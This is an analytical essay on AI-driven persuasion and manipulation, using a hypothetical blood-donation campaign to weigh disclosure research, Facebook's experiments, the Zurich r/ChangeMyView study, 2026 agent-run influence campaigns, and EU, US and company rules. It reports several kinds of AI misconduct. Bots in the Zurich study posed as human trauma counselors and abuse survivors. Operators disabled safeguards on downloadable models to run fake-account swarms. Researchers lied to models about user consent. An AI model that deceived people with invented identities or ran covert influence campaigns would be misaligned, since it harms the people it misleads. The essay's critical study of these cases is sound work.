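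Most of the evidence goes against the idea that disclosing a nudge weakens it. *Defaults at Work*, a field experiment on standing desks, cites several studies in which telling people that they were being nudged, how the nudge worked or what it was for didn't significantly reduce its effect. The people who were told also didn't feel less free or less satisfied with their choice. In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) found that people were more likely to go along with an online default when its designers volunteered an explanation, possibly because the openness made the designers seem more trustworthy.

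The details of the disclosure matter here too. In *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, a field experiment on food sales, customers bought about as much fresh fruit with a notice saying that the shop wanted to help them choose healthy food as they did without one. The notice stated the purpose of the nudge but didn't mention that the shop had rearranged its products.

### When an effect survives disclosure

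If a method works just as well after people learn about it, its effect probably doesn't depend on their ignorance. This is a good answer to the charge of hidden influence if people took in the disclosure and learned something new from it. But it applies only to the facts disclosed, and an AI label discloses very little.

We can learn much less about pressure from whether an effect survives disclosure. In the charity chats described earlier, participants knew that all five other group members were bots, and some still felt pushed to donate. An employee may know exactly why she has a donation appointment and keep it because she thinks her manager will see a cancellation. Telling her about the default would not relieve that pressure and might even increase it. Some defaults also work through inertia, and people may not get around to canceling even after a full explanation.

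A weaker effect also does not prove that the original influence was manipulative. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics, with instructions not to fabricate evidence or deceive. It persuaded fewer people after a warning that it was politically biased, so a warning can lead people to discount good reasons too. But some discounting is sensible when a speaker turns out to be an advocate, because an advocate leaves out facts that support the other side.

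A blood service testing its own campaign would therefore need to measure more than the number of donors before and after a disclosure. It could also ask residents whether they had felt able to say no.

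## Unannounced influence on real platforms

The people in the persuasion experiments had signed up for a study, and most of them were paid to read what the AI wrote. On a real platform, people scroll past most of what they see, and an organizer can try to influence them without telling them. Only a few such attempts have become public in any detail. Two involved Facebook and happened long before language models could hold a conversation.

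### Facebook's voting message

On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, nearly every adult American who opened Facebook saw a box at the top of the page encouraging them to vote. It had a link to a list of polling places, a count of users who had reported voting, and an "I Voted" button. It also showed the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. A random 1% of users saw the box without the faces, and another 1% saw no box. The experiment covered about 61 million people, and Facebook didn't tell anyone that it was an experiment.

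In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) checked about 6.3 million of these users against public voting records. People who saw the box with faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no box (95% interval roughly 0.06 to 0.72). The box without faces made no detectable difference, so seeing friends' faces seems to have mattered more than the reminder.

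The message also affected people through their friends. Each close friend who saw the faces raised a user's chance of voting by about 0.22 percentage points, where "close" meant that the two interacted a lot on Facebook. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 more through friends. (Since 0.39% of 60 million is about 234,000, the direct total must rest on narrower assumptions about whom the message could affect.) The estimate for friends is less certain than it looks, because the comparison group was so small that hardly anyone had many close friends who saw nothing. A repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election again found an effect on both recipients and their close friends.

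On these figures, the spillover was nearly five times the direct effect. Among the Zurich blood donors it was slightly smaller than the direct effect, partly because each donor had only one partner in the study, while a Facebook user can have several close friends.

The faces also raised the share of people who clicked "I Voted" by 2.1 points, about five times their effect on actual voting. An agent that counted pledges to give blood could overestimate its success in the same way.

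The message openly encouraged users to vote, and the faces it showed belonged to real friends who had clicked the button. Facebook did not tell users about the experiment, the different versions of the message or the comparison with voting records. Users who learned this later might object to the research, but they would have little reason to feel tricked into voting.

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain pointed out in 2014 that Facebook could show such a box only to people likely to support one candidate. Every word in it would still be true, and the people who saw it wouldn't notice that others had been unfairly left out. A blood drive has no opposing candidate, but the residents also couldn't tell from their own screens why the agent had picked them or whom it had skipped.

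### The emotional-contagion study

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether emotions spread between people through the feed. For one group, the software hid some of the friends' posts that contained positive words, and for another, some that contained negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden on a given viewing. Comparison groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

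Users who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, and very slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in any one person. It may not have been an effect on mood, since people can write more gloomily to match the tone of their feed without feeling worse. Kramer and colleagues argued that even tiny effects matter at Facebook's scale, where they could change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

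The effect was small, but many users were angry that Facebook had tried to make some people's feeds gloomier without asking them. The paper said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. That is hard to take seriously, since nobody reading the policy would have expected this experiment. Two of the researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, which decided that its ethics board didn't need to review it because they used only results that Facebook had collected. The journal later published an expression of concern about whether Facebook had fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

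Kramer, who worked at Facebook, said the company wanted to test a common worry that friends' cheerful posts make people feel left out, and was also concerned that negative posts might drive users away. He apologized for the anxiety the paper had caused and wrote that the research's benefits may not have justified that anxiety.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer made a better defense, arguing that Facebook's software already decided which posts people saw, and nobody knew how those decisions affected their mood. If a company may change the feed for everyone without testing the consequences, it seems odd to condemn it for changing the feed for some people to learn what happens. This is a good reply to anyone who objects only to the filtering. But users who accept a filter that picks interesting posts haven't agreed to one that picks posts to change how they feel. However small the effect, Susser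 and colleagues would object that the experiment gave the filter a new purpose and hid it from users.

The voting message caused much less anger at first, although its estimated effect on behavior was far greater. People could see that message and ignore it, but they had no way to notice that a friend's post was missing.

### AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds, even partly, award a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 AI accounts there without telling the users or the moderators.

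*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the system worked. It based some replies on the post alone. For others, a second model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and the system tailored the reply to that profile. A third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post by someone who had asked to be challenged, the system drafted 16 replies, had a language model judge them in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay.

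The accounts also invented identities. According to the moderators, one claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counselor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In their instructions, the researchers told the model that the users had given informed consent, though none had, and that it needn't worry about ethics or privacy.

After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed 1,532 of them and found that 67.2% mentioned an identity or claimed one. The AI claimed an identity or personal background of its own in 42.9% of the comments and referred to the identity of others in 46.1%, with some comments doing both.

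The 67.2% figure for "identity targeting" covers more than comments that exploited somebody's personal profile. The examples include a comment that mentions teenagers and another that mentions American tourists, either of which could appear in an ordinary argument. The 42.9% figure is more damning, because an AI has no profession or childhood to report. Jaidka and Ahmed also found appeals to firsthand experience in 64.7% of comments and formal credentials in only 3.9%, so the accounts mostly posed as people who had been through something rather than as experts. A language model labeled the comments, and the researchers spot-checked its identity labels on 100 comments.

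Many reports give the number of comments as 1,783, about 250 more than the released archive contains. The most likely explanation is that 1,783 counts everything the accounts posted and the archive is incomplete, since it contains comments from only 33 of the experiment's 34 accounts. If so, the percentages describe only the archived comments.

The Zurich researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reported that personalized comments earned a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%. The model trained on successful comments earned one 9% of the time, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The comparison with humans is rough because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to write rival replies. The comparison between the AI conditions is more informative. Guessing people's personal traits, one of the most invasive parts of the experiment, seems to have added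 almost nothing, much as personal information did in the controlled experiments.

The university's ethics commission had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It warned the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. The moderators also complained that the researchers later switched from arguments based on general values to personalized ones without consulting the commission again.

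The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended. They apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking them. They said they had read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful, and that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible. They added that their findings could help platforms defend themselves against people with worse motives.

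The moderators published a full account on April 26. They had filed a complaint with the university, asked it to block publication and demanded a public apology. They also noted that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its users. Such a study can measure whether recruited readers find an argument convincing, but not whether it changes the mind of the person who started the discussion. The Zurich researchers would have lost that evidence by using OpenAI's method, but the forum's members had never agreed to provide it.

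Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level," banned the accounts and announced legal demands against the university. The university had given the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights important. After the public reaction, the researchers decided not to publish. The faculty's ethics commission said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

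The researchers can defend trying to change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, because everyone who posts there asks to be persuaded, but this doesn't justify how they did it. When a stranger writes that she is a trauma counselor, readers reasonably treat what she says about trauma as evidence. If she doesn't exist, that evidence is false, even if her argument is sound. The bots in version D of the blood drive that claim to have donated also give readers false evidence. The Reddit awards experiment of 2026 also used accounts that looked human, without the recipients' consent, but those accounts offered only brief praise and a badge.

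### Campaigns that AI agents ran in 2026

People still read the comments in the Zurich experiment, but agents reportedly took over much more of the work in 2026. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times article, reported that Iran, China and Israeli firms had used AI agents for every stage of influence campaigns. The operators used Chinese models that anyone can download, and in most cases they had turned off the safeguards. Hundreds of agents then opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and coordinated their messages. Much of this comes from unnamed US officials, and the article calls the campaigns crude.

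The Iranian campaign is the best documented. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, describes accounts that posed as ordinary Americans in major cities and attracted nearly 80,000 followers. These accounts appear to be the network described in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed 35 accounts that shared memes against the Republican Party and posts about immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of them.

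Meta described a much more modest operation than the officials did. It said the operators used AI to create *some* of the content, and Axios judged that the tactics weren't especially novel. Thirty-five accounts also seem too few for hundreds of agents. Both descriptions could be right, since the campaign may have been larger on platforms Meta can't see, but the officials haven't published the evidence for full automation. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) adds that the company hadn't yet seen such groups deploy agents extensively at scale.

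Meta called the Iranian campaign's reach "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited." The operators wrote to prominent politicians and news outlets to propose collaborations, without success. Nobody has shown that the campaign changed anyone's vote or opinion. Even the follower count is hard to interpret, because people follow meme accounts for the jokes and some followers may be fake.

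One of the two Israeli campaigns came from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company. A US official told the Times that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts, which commented on Israel's coming election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and says it was testing how people could misuse a model with weak safeguards. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), co-founder Maor Sellek said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents, but that only about 1,000 worked. He added that the agents' comments weren't very successful at boosting engagement.

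Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but also with an attempt to inflame an argument. Either way, the people who replied to these accounts didn't know they were talking to software, and, as in Zurich, a research purpose doesn't change that. Much less is public about the other Israeli campaign or the Chinese one, which officials say had state backing.

People also still run influence operations with AI as an assistant. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) mentions Iranian propagandists who used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor at the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova who used it to mass-produce articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that hid behind fake journalists and a think tank.

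### Whether these campaigns change minds

Schroeder and colleagues, who warned about AI swarms in *Science* in January 2026, worry less about any single persuasive message than about false consensus. A swarm could exploit social proof by maintaining hundreds of apparently independent voices for months. If this is right, experiments on single conversations could miss most of the danger.

So far, there is little evidence of such effects outside experiments. The International AI Safety Report concluded in early 2026 that people had used AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. DiResta likewise treats it as an open question whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns influence public opinion at all.

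Real campaigns are likely to do worse than experiments for several reasons, the most important of which is probably attention. Researchers pay participants for their attention, so experiments measure the effect of a conversation on people who actually have it. Suppose a full conversation with the blood service's agent raised a resident's chance of donating by 10 percentage points. If all 10,000 adults in the town had that conversation, the service would gain 1,000 donors. If 3% of them did, it would gain 30.

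Real audiences also hear from many other people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that estimating an effect on society from the effect of one conversation requires knowing what that conversation replaces. An AI may change more if it argues with someone who would otherwise have heard nothing than if it replaces a human canvasser. Their human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so the AI's advantage may not hold against a friend or a family doctor.

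Earlier campaigns give the skeptics some support. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no average effect on people's choice of candidate. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the Russian accounts that posed as Americans on Twitter before the 2016 election. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, and 1% of the users in the sample accounted for 70% of it. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

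These results are less reassuring for a prosocial campaign than for a political one. Facebook's voting message, like a blood drive, only had to get people to do something most of them already approved of.

The lack of visible effects is also weaker evidence than it seems, because we mostly know about campaigns that were caught, and crude ones are presumably easier to catch. The r/ChangeMyView moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them, which a team that wanted to stay hidden wouldn't have done. By then the accounts had been debating the subreddit's members for four months. Reddit had detected many of the accounts by itself, but that didn't expose the experiment.

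Even after a campaign comes to light, its effect is hard to measure without a comparison group. Bond and colleagues estimated that Facebook's voting message produced 340,000 extra votes, about 0.14% of the voting-age population. Turnout as a share of that population rose by about 0.6 percentage points between the 2006 and 2010 congressional elections, and nobody could have told from the national totals that the message might account for part of the increase. Facebook could estimate the effect only because it had deliberately withheld the message from some people.

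The people who do have data often have reasons to distort it. Hired propagandists want to impress their clients, a platform would rather not admit that a campaign worked on its users, and a company caught running fake accounts has an incentive to say the accounts failed, as IntelEye did.

The argument that we wouldn't see a secret campaign if it worked is consistent with any amount of influence, including none, so it isn't evidence that such campaigns succeed. The known campaigns of 2026 probably changed few minds, but none came close to testing what a competent campaign could do by posting in a single town's groups for a year.

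The blood service would be better placed than any of these outside observers to measure its agent's influence. It knows who donates, and by leaving a random tenth of the town alone, it could learn fairly precisely how much difference the agent makes. Residents have no such comparison, and if the agent hid its work, they might never learn that the service had tried to influence them.

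## Public attitudes and existing rules

Residents can't object to a campaign they never learn about, but researchers can survey people in advance about what kinds of influence they would accept. Most of these surveys are about governments and nudges rather than AI agents. They still give some idea of how a town might react to the blood service's plans and how well the law matches what people care about.

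### What people accept from governments

In September 2015, Reisch and Sunstein surveyed about 7,000 people in six countries for *Do Europeans like nudges?* (2016), asking whether they approved of 15 hypothetical policies. Most were popular. In each country, between 76% and 88% approved of a campaign against using a phone while driving that showed vivid, sometimes graphic pictures.

Two of the policies would require movie theaters to discourage smoking and overeating, one through public education messages and the other through subliminal advertisements shown too fast for anyone to notice. A third policy resembles a donation drive. The government would assume on every tax return that the person wants to give €50 to the Red Cross, unless they say otherwise.

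| Share who approved | Open messages | Subliminal messages | €50 donation by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 77% | 54% | 48% |
| United Kingdom | 67% | 49% | 25% |
| France | 66% | 40% | 29% |
| Germany | 63% | 42% | 23% |
| Hungary | 40% | 37% | 37% |
| Denmark | 35% | 25% | 14% |

Hiding the message lowered approval by 18 to 26 points in four countries, and by less in Hungary and Denmark, where even the open messages were unpopular. Reisch and Sunstein's conclusion that Europeans reject clearly manipulative nudges seems too strong, since a majority of Italians and nearly half of the British approved of the subliminal messages. As many Italians approved of them as approved of keeping sweets away from supermarket checkouts. A good aim apparently makes people much more tolerant, even of the textbook example of manipulation.

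The donation default got less support in every country except Hungary, where it tied, although it is done openly and anyone can refuse. Reisch and Sunstein think people object to the government taking their money without their active consent, even for a good cause. A blood service that booked everyone an appointment by default might meet the same objection.

Americans' support for nudges also depended on the method. Jung and Mellers (2016), in *American attitudes toward nudges*, found that 82% of a sample of 800 supported giving people information about organ donation when they get a driver's license, while 39% supported making them donors unless they opt out. In a separate sample of 250, only 20% supported road markings that slow drivers by creating an illusion of speed. But 58% supported putting salads first in school cafeterias, which also works on people who aren't thinking about it.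 Americans don't seem to reject every influence that operates outside awareness. Jung and Mellers suspect that the unpopular nudges struck people as deceptive or intrusive, or that people didn't trust the government with them.

A prosocial aim also does not necessarily increase support for a nudge. Describing a nudge as good for society rather than for the individual made no overall difference to support. Jung and Mellers also cite a survey in Sweden and the United States in which people preferred nudges that benefit the person being nudged over those that benefit others.

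### Who is doing the influencing

People are more willing to accept influence from institutions they trust. For *Trusting nudges?*, Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser (2018) surveyed people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, South Korea and the United States. They estimate that about 55% of people with the lowest possible trust in public institutions would approve of encouraging energy companies to enroll customers in green power by default, compared with almost 95% of those with the highest.

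People with more trust were also more likely to approve of covert methods. On their figures, approval of subliminal advertising was about 20 percentage points higher at the highest trust score than at the lowest, roughly the same as the average difference across the 15 policies. The public might therefore approve of a trusted blood service doing things it shouldn't. Smokers, who were partly the target of the subliminal advertising, were about 7 points less likely to approve of it than otherwise similar people.

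*Whom Do We Trust on Social Policy Interventions?* (Osman and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 1,667 people in the United States and Britain. Participants judged transparent nudges more ethical than opaque ones, and they trusted scientists who proposed nudges more than they trusted a government working group. They trusted even made-up interventions from scientists more than real ones from the working group, so trust in the source is not evidence that a method is sound.

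For AI, the best evidence comes from *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026). The researchers asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine that a campaign wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about and disagreed with the campaign on. They varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether people would talk to a human or a chatbot. Persuasive intent lowered acceptability ratings on a seven-point scale by 0.50 points in the United States and 0.57 in Britain. Using AI lowered them by about as much (0.58 and 0.55), and also made people think worse of the organization responsible.

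Yet people were just as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the human. The blood service might therefore use an AI agent to fill its appointments and learn only later that it had lost some of the town's goodwill. The penalty could be smaller for blood donation because hardly anyone opposes it.

Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports that, in a poll of 1,000 American adults, 73.7% said a political campaign should always disclose that AI wrote its messages. But Gallup found that 62% of Americans consider it unacceptable for businesses to use AI-made people or voices in advertisements even with a clear notice, and version D of the blood drive invents people without giving any notice.

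### What approval can justify

Reisch and Sunstein say that survey answers shouldn't settle policy, because a policy that sounds good can turn out to be useless or harmful. They also describe public approval as a kind of permission for officials. That describes its political effect fairly, but it doesn't explain well what approval can justify.

A majority can't consent for the people who said no. If 54% of a town approved of subliminal messages, the other 46% would be exposed to them too. Approval also covers only what the question described. A resident who tells a pollster that the blood service should "use data to find more donors" hasn't agreed to version B's search of her phone records for signs that other people copy her. Answers can also depend on how the options are presented. Sunstein and colleagues describe research in which people preferred information to defaults when they compared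 the two, but supported both about equally when they judged each separately.

People may also misjudge what they are approving. *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs* collected examples from 961 people in 27 countries who suspected someone had manipulated them without their awareness. They generally believed they had still kept some free choice. If that belief makes people relaxed about covert influence, their approval counts for less when the belief is false.

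Disapproval is more useful to a campaign's organizers. On the account of manipulation as hidden influence, whether something is manipulative depends partly on what people can reliably assume about how others treat them. If most residents say they would object to version B, the blood service can hardly claim that they take such searches for granted. The service could survey 300 residents inexpensively before the campaign.

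### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal rule on manipulation by AI. The ban in Article 5(1)(a), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, has several conditions, and a system must meet all of them for the ban to apply, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Suppose the town is in the EU and the service runs version D, with bots that pose as neighbors who have donated.

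The system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Version D does, because the bots lie about who they are. Version E is less clear. Its agent tells no lies, and nobody told it to use guilt, so whether it manipulates "purposefully" raises the philosophical problem of machine intention.

The technique must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior. Because the effect alone is enough, a service couldn't defend itself by saying it never meant to distort anything. Doubling the number of donors would be a material change in behavior, but the distortion must come from "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". A resident who thinks that ten neighbors found donating painless is badly informed about something relevant, though the service could reply that everything she read about the procedure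 was accurate.

She must then have made a decision that she would not otherwise have made. This is almost impossible to show for one person, since she might have donated anyway. It's much easier to show for a group, which the article also covers. If the service had kept a comparison group, the evidence would be in its own records.

Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person who makes it or to someone else. Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, mentions serious effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. An hour at a donation center and a sore arm are far less serious. A covert campaign with a beneficial result can therefore deceive a whole town and still fall outside the ban. In the terms of the Google DeepMind evaluation, the ban requires outcome harm as well as process harm.

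However, the benefit doesn't protect every version of the campaign. A man under heavy pressure to donate might hide a heart condition from the nurse, or a recent infection that could make a transfusion patient ill. Screening catches many such problems, but a service that knew its agent was pushing ineligible people to lie would have trouble arguing that harm was unlikely.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain that the Act doesn't cover systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Act also excludes testing before a product's release, but not tests in real-world conditions. A blood service that ran its ordinary agent on real residents and called it a pilot probably wouldn't qualify for either exclusion.

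The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and became enforceable that August. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had yet announced any action under Article 5, so nobody knows how strictly regulators will interpret these conditions.

### The EU's disclosure duties

Article 50 of the Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty doesn't depend on harm, and it has applied since August 2, 2026. Amendments that took effect a few days earlier, described in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not this duty. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that the transparency duties apply whatever a system's risk class.

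Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply, a grace period that has just ended. A resident reading a post in a Facebook group can't see the mark, so it does little for her. FEDIL's *AI Act update* reports that breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

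As soon as its bots start talking to residents, Version D breaks the duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI. Version E complies because its agent says that it is an AI. But the agent doesn't have to disclose its method, even though disclosing the aim and instructions is what weakened the chatbot's effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data for targeting, to explain the main criteria for choosing their audience. These rules apply only to political advertising, so they don't require the blood service to tell the residents in version B why they received its message.

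Data protection law fills part of this gap. According to the Commission's guidelines, a system the AI Act allows can still be illegal for other reasons, such as having no legal basis for processing personal data. The EU's general data protection rules normally require an organization that gets someone's data from another source to tell them so, at the latest when it first contacts them. Version B's secret search of phone and social-media data would almost certainly break these rules. Version A collects names from neighbors, which are also personal data, but it tells the people it invites how it chose them.

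It may be hard to say who has to comply. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) observe in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that the law assigns duties to roles such as provider and deployer, while an agent may combine one company's model with another's software and a third party's data. If the blood service bought an agent that labeled itself and a contractor's add-on removed the label, the service, the seller and the contractor could each blame the others.

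### California's bot law

A law California passed in 2018 would forbid version D only if the bot were used to get people to buy or sell something or to influence their vote. The law prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication for one of those ends. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

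Giving blood is neither a purchase nor a vote, so a Californian blood service could run version D without breaking this law. The same bots would be illegal if they posed as satisfied customers of a gym. Limiting the law to purchases and votes is a sensible way to avoid restricting ordinary speech, and it doesn't imply that deceiving people for a good cause is fine. But it means the law doesn't protect people from prosocial deception.

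### Research-ethics rules

If a university studied the campaign, stricter rules could apply. In the United States, federally supported research on people normally requires informed consent. An ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study wouldn't be practical without the waiver, and the waiver wouldn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must explain the study to participants afterward.

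The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective non-deceptive method is feasible. Whether such a method is feasible depends heavily on how researchers phrase their question. Researchers who want to know how to recruit more donors can test version C's labeled bots, but those who want to know how well version D's fake neighbors work have to deceive people. The researchers on r/ChangeMyView defended their study with the second kind of question. An ethics board therefore has to ask whether the narrower question is worth answering, as well as whether it requires deception.

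Trials that treat whole communities raise the question of who can agree to them. The Ottawa Statement (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012), a set of guidelines for trials that randomize groups, says a community leader may permit a trial but can't consent for individuals. A mayor could let researchers into the town, but residents who took part would still need to consent or be covered by a waiver.

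The statement counts people as participants if they are the intended recipients of an intervention, if researchers directly manipulate their environment, or if researchers interact with them or obtain identifiable private information to collect data about them. Someone reached only by spillover may fit none of these descriptions. Suppose a stranger at a bus stop overhears a seed talking about donating blood. If nobody records anything about the stranger, she probably isn't a participant, even if she gives blood the next day.

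That is reasonable for accidental effects, but a seeding campaign approaches the seeds *in order to* reach their friends, so there is a good case for treating those friends as intended recipients. Researchers can't ask for the friends' consent in advance without knowing who they will be, but they could announce the trial to the whole town and let people opt out of data collection. The announcement might make the results less clear, as the researchers who ran the larger Honduran trial feared.

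None of these protections apply if the campaign isn't research, which the federal rules define as work designed to produce generalizable knowledge. A blood service that tests 40 appeals on residents just to find the one that brings in the most donors may not need ethics board review, but a professor who tests two of them for a journal article does.

### Company and platform policies

AI companies can also restrict a campaign through their terms of use. They revise these documents often, so the dates matter.

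OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to use its services to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities. They separately ban political campaigning and lobbying, but that ban wouldn't affect a blood drive. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its framework for severe risks and left the problem to its other policies.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, to cover models that could substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations and cause harm on a severe scale. One town's blood drive would be far below that threshold. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI is more relevant because it forbids passing off AI-generated content as purely human work in order to deceive people. It allows exceptions where substantial benefits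 to the public outweigh the harm, so a blood service might ask for one.

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires chatbots and agents that deal with the public to disclose that they are AI. Under its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model may appeal to emotions only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or create false impressions through selective emphasis. The limit on selective emphasis would rule out the version C bots that report only the streets where donations went up. As a rough test, the constitution suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

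This is closer to the philosophical accounts than any of the laws are, but a model can follow such guidance only if it has information about the campaign it is part of. An agent writing one friendly message may not be told that 30 others are going to the same street. A customer can also lie to it, as the r/ChangeMyView researchers lied to the models they used. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks in 2025, but most of the industry's risk-management initiatives remain voluntary.

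Reddit allows bots, and many of its forums depend on them for routine moderation. Its sitewide rules forbid manipulating votes and impersonating people or organizations in a misleading way. Individual forums can add their own restrictions, such as r/ChangeMyView's ban on undisclosed AI comments. A bot that posed as an invented donor might not be impersonating anyone, so a forum's disclosure rule could matter more than the sitewide rule on impersonation.

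### Which versions the rules reach

The table shows how these rules apply to the five versions of the blood drive, assuming the town is in the relevant jurisdiction and the service uses the relevant company's model.

| Rule | Versions that break it | Versions that might |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | None as described | D or E, if significant harm is likely |
| EU duty to disclose an AI | D | A or B, if people can't tell that an AI is writing to them |
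| EU data protection law | B | E, if it stores people's emotional weaknesses without a legal basis |
| California's bot law | None | None |
| Research-ethics rules | None unless the campaign is a study | Any version studied without consent or a waiver |
| AI companies' policies | D | C, if it reports selectively; E, if it exploits weaknesses |

Version E is the hardest to stop. The agent identifies itself and tells the truth, and donating blood harms hardly anyone, so most of these laws would allow it to keep searching for the appeal each resident finds hardest to refuse. The clearest limits on that search are in the AI companies' own policies, but the blood service could avoid those by switching to a model it can download and run itself.

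## Arguments about steering a population toward a good end

Accounts of manipulation mostly describe one person influencing another. A seeding campaign is harder to judge because it works through people's friends, each resident sees only a few of its thousands of messages, and someone has chosen its numerical target for the whole town. It may also save lives, and people disagree about how far that excuses its methods.

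### Whether a good end excuses the means

Showing that a campaign is manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three views with the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, he shouldn't have done it, a conclusion few people accept. If it is wrong *pro tanto*, it always counts against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. The interrogator then did the right thing, though he should have used an honest method if one would have worked. If it is wrong only *prima facie*, there is a presumption against it that some situations, like this one, cancel completely, so he had no reason to look for an honest method. On a combination of the last two views, a bluff in a card game isn't wrong at all, while other manipulation counts against an act but can be outweighed.

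The best case for deceiving residents is that a false post takes an hour of someone's time and leaves them with a sore arm, while the blood might save a patient's life. But the lies aren't responsible for all the blood that the campaign collects. If an honest campaign would bring in 300 donors and a dishonest one 330, only the extra 30 donors can justify the lies. The service could perhaps find those 30 by opening on Saturdays, and on the pro tanto view it has to try that first.

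Deception might be justified in a real emergency, after every honest method had failed. Raising the share of adults who donate from 4% to 8% isn't that kind of emergency, and a service that needs donors to come back every year has a lot to lose if they find out they were deceived.

Who benefits also matters. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging, defend nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves". Van den Hoven (2020), in *Nudging for others' sake*, points out that this standard doesn't fit attempts to get healthcare workers vaccinated against flu, where the main benefit goes to patients. A reminder helps a nurse who wants the shot but keeps forgetting to get it. If she has decided against the shot, the same reminder serves only other people's ends, so the standard doesn't support it.

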